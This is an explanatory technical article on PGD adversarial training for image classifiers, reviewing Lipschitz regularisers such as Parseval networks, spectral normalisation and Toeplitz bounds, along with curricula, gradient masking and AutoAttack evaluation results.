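# Lipschitz regularisation and curriculum schemes in PGD adversarial training

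## PGD adversarial training and the weaknesses its refinements address

PGD adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. An attack algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD) alters each training input to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered inputs instead of the originals. The method dates from 2017, and most work on it concerns image classifiers. Its many later refinements include Lipschitz regularisation methods, which penalise a network whose output or loss changes too fast as the input changes, and curriculum schemes, which start with weak attacks and strengthen them during training.

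This work addresses adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a model get them wrong. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows a well-known case in which a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for a person to notice. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and is meaningful only with a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change over all pixels.

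Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attacker can therefore change every pixel, but by no more than 8 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly when there is no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a particular attack, so the figure means little unless the attack is named.

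### The objective and one training update

Researchers trained on adversarial examples well before 2017. As Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, recount, Szegedy and colleagues mixed them into the training data in 2014. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack cheap enough to run during training. Networks trained against FGSM stayed vulnerable to attacks that take several steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then stated the aim as a single optimisation problem:

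$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with correct label y drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, δ for the perturbation, and L for the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the inner maximum were small enough for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly while training a large network, so training uses the perturbation that a particular attack finds, and the true maximum may be higher than the loss at that perturbation.

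FGSM approximates the maximum in one step of full size, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). PGD takes several smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge. Each training update begins with a random start, which adds noise within the budget to each image in the batch. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, shifts every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and projects. It does this K times with the weights held fixed, then adjusts the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the loss at the attacked images.

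With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel of brightness 100 can range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and its gradient is positive, the first step moves it to 107. The gradient is still positive at the second step, which moves the pixel to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. By the third step all the other pixels have moved too, and the gradient at this pixel has turned negative, so the pixel moves to 106. The network trains on an image in which this pixel has brightness 106. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.00001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 10, but a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero does not move.

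For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Their wide network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under PGD-20, the same attack with twenty steps. They had some reason to trust so short an attack, because restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image produced many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher loss.

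### Lipschitz constants and curricula

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest ratio of output change to input change:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \ne x'} \frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, while the local constant covers only pairs in a small region around one input. For example, a function of one number might have slope 1 up to x = 5 and slope 10 beyond it. Its global constant is 10, but its local constant within a distance of 1 around x = 2 is 1. Moving the input from 2 to 2.1 changes the output by 0.1, while the global constant implies only that the change is at most 1. Similarly, a small constant for a classifier limits how much a small perturbation can shift its scores, but the global constant can greatly overstate how sensitive those scores are around any actual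 image.

Curriculum learning means training on easy material before hard material. Ordinarily this might mean starting with clear photographs and moving on to blurred ones, but in adversarial training the images stay the same and the attack gets harder. A trainer could, for example, raise ε evenly from 0 to 8/255 over the first 16 passes through the data (epochs), reaching 2/255 after four epochs and 4/255 after eight. Or the trainer could keep ε fixed and increase the number of PGD steps from one to three and finally to seven.

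### Four weaknesses

The most visible drawback of PGD adversarial training is lower clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 87.3% clean accuracy with adversarial training and 95.2% with normal training. Nine years of work have narrowed this gap but not closed it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 published robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models averaged 87.49% clean accuracy, 7.59 points less than the ordinary ones. Their robust accuracy averaged 53.44% under AutoAttack, the field's common test. The most robust model, a very large network, reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

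*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a two-class problem in which robustness requires giving up some clean accuracy. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features each have a mean shifted only slightly towards the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time, so a normally trained classifier relies on that average. An attacker who can change every feature by twice that shift can reverse the weak features' correlation with the label, making their average predict the wrong class almost every time. The paper proves that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this problem has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

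That proof covers one distribution and does not show how much of the gap on real photographs has the same cause. Probably not all of it does. In Bunzel's data, the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary classifier by an average of 5.85 points in clean accuracy, compared with 12.01 for the full set of 98, so the most robust models did not have the lowest clean accuracy.

Robust overfitting is a stranger problem. In ordinary deep learning it usually pays, or at least does no harm, to train for as long as possible. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10 the robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then climbed to 51.4% by the end, although the robust error on the training images kept falling. They found the same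 pattern on other datasets under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Smoother learning-rate schedules only made the curve smoother, and changing the size of the network did not remove the effect. Stopping early, or averaging the weights over training, limits the damage. The phenomenon also complicates every comparison between methods, because a refinement can look like progress when its inventors report their best checkpoint and set it against the last checkpoint of plain PGD training. (Catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in networks trained with single-step attacks, is a separate phenomenon.)

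PGD adversarial training also requires a lot of computation. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so an update with K steps takes K + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one, or eight times as much with seven steps, according to *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020). *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that seven-step training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on a Titan X graphics card. It reduces this time by computing the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same backward pass. *Fast is better than free* (2020) uses single-step attacks to reduce computation. A curriculum can also save time, since its early epochs need fewer attack steps.

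The last weakness is that training can stall. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks under PGD training collapse to predicting one class for every image, although the same networks learned an accurate classifier from clean images. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proved that for linear classifiers this collapse is optimal once the attack budget ε is large enough. With two classes, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If ε exceeds the largest input value, the attacker can blank out the image, and the reduction outweighs anything the image could add to the score, so the best choice of weights is zero.

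The theorem does not cover deep networks, but they show a similar tendency. Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10 and found that under large perturbation budgets the gradients were small and the weights barely moved from their starting point. At the end of training, the gradients were large and did not vanish. Their analysis attributes this to the attack. A tiny change in the weights can make the worst perturbation jump to a different place, which can change the gradient with respect to the weights by up to 2εC, where ε is the perturbation budget and C is the Lipschitz constant of that gradient with respect to the input.

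In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) kept the budget at 8/255 but replaced PGD with the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout. They suspect that training on strong examples early on causes the network to overfit to them. Liu and colleagues describe a different mechanism, but both findings favour starting with weaker attacks. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves for logistic regression that the large learning rates that speed up ordinary training can keep the adversarial loss above a fixed constant for the whole run.

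### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

PGD may have a low success rate because a network has few adversarial examples or because PGD cannot find them. In the second case, called gradient masking, the network's gradients are a poor guide for the attack, so the network only appears robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on this effect. Some contained operations with no usable derivative. Others added randomness, which made any single gradient unreliable, or ran such long chains of computation that the gradients vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partly. PGD adversarial training was also among the nine and withstood attack, with 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

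Large scores alone can also cause masking. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 5 and the only other class a score of 3. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the correct class 88%, and the cross-entropy loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no predictions, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the other class's probability drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD stays where it started.

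In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient entries were nearly all zero. PGD became effective once they divided the model's scores by a constant. They found that PGD's fixed step size also inflates results. The loss levels off after a few iterations, so more steps of the same size hardly strengthen the attack.

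Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, an attack without access to gradients beats one with access, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or attack success does not rise with the budget. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs do not cover every case of masking, so passing the checks proves little.

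Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to adjust. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the model misclassify, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows, restarting from the best point found so far. This removes the fixed step size as a source of error.
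- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio. It divides the gap between the correct class and a chosen wrong class by another difference between scores, so multiplying all scores by 100 changes nothing. It tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
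- **Square Attack** uses no gradients at all. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the scores move the right way, so useless gradients cannot stop it.

Croce and Hein report the following robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for every model except the last, which uses a nearly equal budget of 0.031.

| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
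|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| A 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| A 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within half a point of each other on the PGD-trained network. The second model appears almost fully robust to an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but its accuracy falls to zero when the attack uses a different loss. On the third model, FAB finds no adversarial examples and Square Attack lowers accuracy the most. Across 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten points in 13 cases.

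AutoAttack's four attacks may be more than a tester needs for networks that do not mask their gradients. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) switched the components on and off and found that the two APGD attacks accounted for practically all the successes against three ordinary robust models. Against a model with obfuscated gradients, adding Square Attack raised the success rate from about 76% to about 87%. AutoAttack is still the usual reference, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely regarded as the most reliable benchmark. However, it does not provide a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. A fifth attack could always lower the measured robust accuracy further, and Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test.

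### Where the two families intervene

Lipschitz regularisers add a term to the loss, so that the outer minimisation runs over L + λR, where R measures how fast the network or its loss changes with the input and λ is the weight of the term. Curricula change the attack instead, replacing the fixed ε or the fixed number of steps K with a value that depends on the stage of training or on the individual image.

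Results against PGD are less reliable evidence of robustness for a regulariser that shrinks the gradient of the loss than for a curriculum that ends in full-strength PGD. PGD follows this gradient to find adversarial examples. The regulariser may flatten the loss across the whole region the attacker can reach, which is real robustness, or only at the training images, which leaves the adversarial examples in place and makes them harder to find. The curriculum runs less of this risk because its last epochs are plain PGD adversarial training.

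## Penalising the norms of the network's layers

The simplest Lipschitz regularisers depend only on the weights. Each layer has a largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. If that factor is small in every layer, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is small too. This holds for every possible input, not only the training images.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

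A classifier outputs one score per class, and its margin m at an image is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. Suppose the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, so that a perturbation δ moves it by a distance of at most L‖δ‖₂. An attacker closes the gap most cheaply by lowering the correct score and raising one rival by the same amount a. This moves the score vector by √2·a and closes the gap by 2a, which is √2 times the distance moved. No other move does better. The gap is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has +1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has length √2. A perturbation therefore closes at most √2·L‖δ‖₂ of the gap, and the prediction cannot change as long as

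$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 4, the radius is 2/5.66, or about 0.35. A perturbation of that length can move the score vector by up to 1.41, which is just enough to produce a tie by lowering the correct score by 1 and raising a rival score by 1.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relation between margin and Lipschitz constant to compute a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that could fool a large network. They also trained networks to enlarge the region around each image where the bound rules out such perturbations.

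The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin m to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies both by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged, so a regulariser that shrinks L doesn't increase the radius if the margins shrink equally fast. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this shrinkage because it favours large margins. The radius is also measured in the ℓ2 norm, so it translates poorly to the ℓ∞ budgets used in most robustness tests.

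### Bounding the network through its layers

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so regularisers work with an upper bound. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector, and it equals the largest singular value of W. Between the linear layers sit activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and never moves two inputs further apart. Two images at distance r are therefore at most ‖W₁‖₂·r apart after the first layer, at most ‖W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂·r apart after the second, and so on through all d layers:

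$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{i=1}^{d} \|W_i\|_2$$

If each layer has a norm of 1.5, the product of the layers' norms grows exponentially with depth and reaches about 58 at ten layers. A margin of 2 then guarantees a radius of only 0.025, compared with 1.41 if every layer had norm 1.

The true Lipschitz constant can be far below the product of the layers' norms, because the two are equal only when each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Both have norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

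Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, measured this looseness on networks with a single hidden layer. They compared the radius from a global product with the radius from a bound that covers only the neighbourhood of each test image. On average, the global radius was 13% to 24% of the local one on CIFAR-10, depending on the regularisation, and 21% to 69% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They concluded that global products would be too coarse to give useful guarantees for deep networks. Penalising the product can still help, since it pushes the weights towards less stretching even when the product is far above the network's true Lipschitz constant.

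The usual way to estimate a spectral norm is power iteration. It starts from a random vector u and repeats two steps:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{Wu}{\|Wu\|_2}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{W^\top v}{\|W^\top v\|_2}, \qquad \|W\|_2 \approx v^\top W u$$

Each round scales the component of u along each singular direction in proportion to the square of W's stretch in that direction, so the direction of greatest stretch soon dominates. If W stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, and u starts with equal components along both, their ratio is 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two. The corresponding estimates of the norm are 2.86 and 2.998. The estimate always approaches the true norm from below. During training, one round per update is enough because the weights barely change between updates and the algorithm can reuse u from the previous update.

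The norm of a convolutional layer is harder to compute. Such a layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across the image. This is still multiplication by a matrix, but for a layer that takes and returns 64 channels of 32×32 pixels, the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536. The kernel's norm is much easier to compute, but it differs from the layer's norm because the layer uses every pixel several times. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 2, 1) has norm √6, or about 2.45, yet it makes a long row of identical pixels four times as bright.

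### Two penalties tested with weaker adversarial training

Wang and colleagues list Parseval networks, the cross-Lipschitz penalty and spectral normalisation among the improvements to PGD adversarial training. The original experiments on these methods combined only spectral normalisation with a multi-step PGD attack.

In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) trained with a one-step attack instead. They started from a bound on how much an attack can raise the expected loss. If the loss has Lipschitz constant λ with respect to the scores and the network has constant Λ, an attack with budget ε can raise the expected loss by at most λΛε. For cross-entropy in the ℓ2 norm, λ is at most √2, so with Λ = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the expected loss would rise by at most about 0.14.

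To hold each layer at a norm of about 1, they penalise weight matrices whose rows are not orthonormal, that is, not of length 1 and at right angles to one another. For a matrix with no more rows than columns the penalty is

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|WW^\top - I\|^2$$

Minimising this fully after every update would cost too much, so the algorithm takes a single gradient step on it:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\,WW^\top W$$

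This step turns each singular value s into s + β(s − s³), so values above 1 fall and values below 1 rise. With β = 0.0003, the setting for CIFAR-10, one step lowers a singular value of 1.5 by only 0.0006, but training repeats it about 78,000 times. Cisse and colleagues found the resulting singular values tightly clustered around 1. The method is stricter than a cap on the norm because it also discourages layers that shrink some directions.

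Two adjustments adapt the idea to modern image classifiers. For a one-dimensional convolution of width 2k + 1, the algorithm divides the output by √(2k + 1) because the convolution reuses each input. Residual networks add a layer's input back to its output, which can double the Lipschitz constant at each block, so twelve blocks can multiply it by 4,096. Parseval networks instead take a weighted average of the two, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The extra step adds almost no computation in convolutional networks. For large fully connected layers, Cisse and colleagues applied it to a random 30% of the rows.

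Their adversarially trained models saw one-step adversarial examples in half of each batch, and FGSM was the only attack in the test. They measured its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 40 dB the perturbation has a hundredth of the length of the image, and at 33 dB about a forty-fifth. On an image of uniform brightness 128 the latter is a change of about three levels per pixel, well short of the 8 that later became standard. These are the accuracies of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

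| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM, 40 dB | FGSM, 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| Ordinary | Parseval | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| Half adversarial | Standard | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| Half adversarial | Parseval | 96.08 | 86.89 | 84.53 |

The Parseval network gains five points at 40 dB without adversarial training, but with it gains almost nothing at 40 dB and loses slightly at 33 dB. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained Parseval network fell from 51.78% to 39.56% at 33 dB, although a variant with orthonormal weights and ordinary residual sums reached 52.60%. Cisse and colleagues describe the combination as effective against strong noise, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The FGSM test also doesn't measure how robust the models were to attacks with several steps.

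Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty takes a different quantity from the margin argument. An attacker needs to close the gap between two scores, and the speed at which the gap can change may be much lower than the speed of the scores themselves. If brightening an image raises all ten scores equally fast, the score vector has a large Lipschitz constant but the prediction is in no danger. Their guarantee therefore uses the gradient of the gap, within a ball of radius R around the image x:

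$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \max_{R>0}\,\min\left\{\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|_2\le R}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_2},\; R\right\}$$

Here c is the predicted class and j runs over the others. A larger ball permits a larger radius but usually contains steeper places, so the best R balances the two. The maximum over the ball is too expensive to compute during training, and the penalty replaces it with the gradients at the n training images:

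$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j,k}\left\|\nabla\big(f_j-f_k\big)(x_i)\right\|_2^2$$

The indices j and k run over all K classes. For a network with one hidden layer, this sum has a closed form in the weights. A deeper network needs automatic differentiation, which made training ten times slower in Hein and Andriushchenko's implementation. The penalty also lacks an advantage of spectral norms because, like the penalties on the gradient of the loss, it measures slopes only at the training images.

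Hein and Andriushchenko used their own attack for adversarial training. It treats the scores as linear around the image and solves for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would alter the prediction under this approximation. They replaced half of each batch with these adversarial examples and used networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. On MNIST, the cross-Lipschitz penalty generally improved both the guaranteed radius and the size of the perturbation that an attack needed, with similar or better clean accuracy. In one example without adversarial training, changing the prediction for a handwritten 1 took a perturbation of length 1.2 with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The image that fooled the network with the penalty looked like something between a 1 and an 8.

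On CIFAR-10 the results were mixed, and the guarantees were no better than with ordinary regularisers. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected that the simple network was the cause. They also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. The attack needed perturbations two to three times as large as it did against networks trained with weight decay or dropout, though clean accuracy was slightly lower. However, an attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest successful perturbation, and they had no guarantee for a network that deep.

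### Spectral normalisation in PGD training

Spectral normalisation comes from work on image generation. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced it to stabilise the discriminator, the network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, brought it to adversarial training. They rescale each weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen cap β:

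$$W_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{W}{\max(1,\ \|W\|_2/\beta)}$$

A cap of 1.6 halves a matrix of norm 3.2 and leaves a matrix of norm 1.2 unchanged. The cap is strictly a constraint rather than a penalty, because it adds no term to the loss.

Farnia and colleagues were after the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. They proved bounds on that gap for several attacks. For the one-step ℓ2 attack, and leaving out a logarithmic term, the bound has the form

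$$E_{\mathrm{test}} \le E_{\mathrm{train}}(\gamma) + \mathcal{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\, d^2 h\log(dh)\;\Phi}{\gamma^2 n}}\right)$$

$$\Phi = \Big\{P\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,P\,S\Big)\Big\}^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}$$

The left side is the error rate on attacked test inputs, and E_train(γ) is the share of attacked training inputs whose margin is γ or less. B is the maximum length of an input, n is the number of training images, h is the width of each of the d layers, and ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared weights. P is the product of the spectral norms, S is the sum of the partial products after one layer, two layers and so on, and κ is a lower bound on the length of the loss gradient.

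Without an attack, only P remains inside the curly brackets. The extra factor arises because a small change in the weights alters both the scores and the perturbation the attack finds. PS is about 9,800 for ten layers of norm 1.5, compared with 10 for ten layers of norm 1. For multi-step PGD, the additional term contains a geometric series. This series levels off if the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient is small enough compared with κ and the step size, and otherwise grows exponentially with the number of steps.

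The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a loss gradient with a norm of at least κ near the data. Networks with masked, vanishing gradients fail the second condition. The bound also covers only errors under the attack in question, so it does not guarantee robustness to other attacks. In practice, it gives a reason to lower the norms. Farnia and colleagues found that spectral normalisation tightened the bound for AlexNet, a small convolutional network, by a factor of about 100,000 for one-step and multi-step attacks.

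They then tested 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method. The PGD attack took 15 steps, and its ℓ2 budget was 5% of the average length of an image. They picked β for each combination on 500 validation images. The following accuracies on CIFAR-10 are under the same kind of PGD attack as in training, in per cent:

| Network and attack norm | Training, no cap | Test, no cap | Training, capped | Test, capped |
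|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ℓ2 | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
| AlexNet, ℓ∞ | 99 | 44 | 86 | 54 |
| Inception, ℓ2 | 99 | 53 | 100 | 58 |
| Inception, ℓ∞ | 98 | 48 | 62 | 56 |
| ResNet, ℓ2 | 99 | 49 | 100 | 55 |
| ResNet, ℓ∞ | 98 | 44 | 72 | 53 |

The cap raised robust test accuracy by 5 to 12 points in every row. In ordinary training the same method left AlexNet's clean accuracy at 79%, so the benefit is mostly specific to training under attack, where overfitting is worse. The cap lengthened PGD training by only 5% for AlexNet and 10 to 11% for ResNet, because the normalisation runs once per update while the attack runs 15 times.

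These gains overstate the method's benefit because the networks without a cap had no other regularisation. In a separate comparison on AlexNet under PGD, validation accuracy was 48% with no regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with ordinary weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation. The advantage of spectral normalisation falls from 12 points to 5 when the baseline uses weight decay. Farnia and colleagues also compared accuracies at the end of training. A network that fits 99% of its attacked training images and half of its test images has overfitted badly, and stopping earlier might have reduced the difference.

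The same experiments show that using the correct norm for convolutions matters. Farnia and colleagues run power iteration with the convolution itself and its transpose, so they never build the large matrix. Miyato and colleagues instead rescale the kernel by its own norm. When Farnia and colleagues tried that method on AlexNet with a cap of 1.6, the two convolutional layers had true norms of 7.72 and 7.45. Training accuracy reached 100%, and validation accuracy dropped from 60% to 55%.

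### A cheaper bound for convolutions

Power iteration processes full-sized feature maps, and a penalty that needs an accurate norm at every update may need ten iterations each time. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a calculation on the kernel alone. The matrix of a one-dimensional convolution is a Toeplitz matrix, whose entries are constant along each diagonal. Apart from effects at the edges, such a matrix multiplies a wave of frequency ω by a factor f(ω), and its norm is at most the largest |f(ω)|. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), the factor is 2 + 2cos ω, which gives a bound of 4 at ω = 0. The true norm on a row of 32 pixels is 3.99, and the bound from Cisse and colleagues, which allows for repeated inputs, is √3·√6, or 4.24.

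An image layer has two frequencies and many channels. With f_ij as the factor from input channel j to output channel i, the bound is

$$\mathrm{LipBound} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{c_{\mathrm{out}}}\ \sup_{\omega_1,\omega_2}\ \sum_{j=1}^{c_{\mathrm{in}}}|f_{ij}(\omega_1,\omega_2)|^2}$$

The algorithm estimates each maximum by trying a grid of ten values per frequency. For a 3×3 kernel, the true maximum may exceed the largest value on the grid by up to 25%. This error is harmless in a penalty but would matter in a certificate. On kernels with 32 input channels from a trained model, the result averaged 98.4% of the true norm and took 0.63 milliseconds, while ten rounds of power iteration averaged 97.2% and took 4.93 milliseconds. In *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, Araujo (2021) also timed whole networks and found the algorithm 4 to 12 times faster.

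The accuracy figures come from kernels with a single output channel. For several output channels, the formula takes the square root of the sum of their squared bounds, which can overstate the norm considerably. A layer that copies 64 channels unchanged has norm 1, but its bound is √64, or 8. The bound is also at least the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so in wide layers the penalty probably acts partly like weight decay.

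Araujo and colleagues put the bound into the loss of PGD adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]+\lambda_1\big(\|\theta_1\|_F+\dots+\|\theta_\ell\|_F\big)+\lambda_2\,\log\prod_{i<\ell}\mathrm{LipBound}(\theta_i)$$

θ_i stands for the weights of layer i, and ℓ is the number of layers. Because of the logarithm, halving the bound of any one layer lowers the loss by the same amount. The penalty leaves out the last, fully connected layer but includes the batch normalisation layers.

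They trained a Wide ResNet with 28 layers for 200 epochs, using ten PGD steps of ε/5 and the usual budget of 8/255. From ten candidates for λ₂ they chose 0.008. The test attacks were PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts, and a bounded version of the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for small ℓ2 perturbations. They set its larger ℓ2 budget, 0.8, so that the attacker has a region of about the same volume as under the ℓ∞ budget. One comparison model used the same penalty with norms from power iteration. Accuracies are in per cent:

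| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | C&W, ℓ2 0.6 | C&W, ℓ2 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 86.4 | 42.6 | 47.7 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT + power iteration | 78.8 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT + Toeplitz bound | 80.8 | 45.7 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 59.1 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT + Toeplitz bound | 55.2 | 21.5 | 29.4 | 22.6 |

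On CIFAR-10, the Toeplitz penalty raises accuracy by 3.1 points against PGD, 7.0 against the weaker ℓ2 attack and 10.4 against the stronger one, but lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the gains are 1.6, 3.1 and 4.3 points, and clean accuracy falls by 3.9. The larger gains under ℓ2 attacks fit the theory, since a layer's spectral norm limits how much it can stretch its input in the ℓ2 norm, and the training attack was ℓ∞.

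On ImageNet, with a 101-layer ResNet and a much smaller λ₂ of 0.001, clean and robust accuracy both improved. Clean accuracy rose from 50.9% to 51.9%. Accuracy under PGD rose from 25.1% to 25.9% at a budget of 0.02 and from 11.8% to 12.3% at 0.031. Under ℓ2 attacks with budgets of 1, 2 and 3, the gains were 3.1, 3.6 and 3.0 points.

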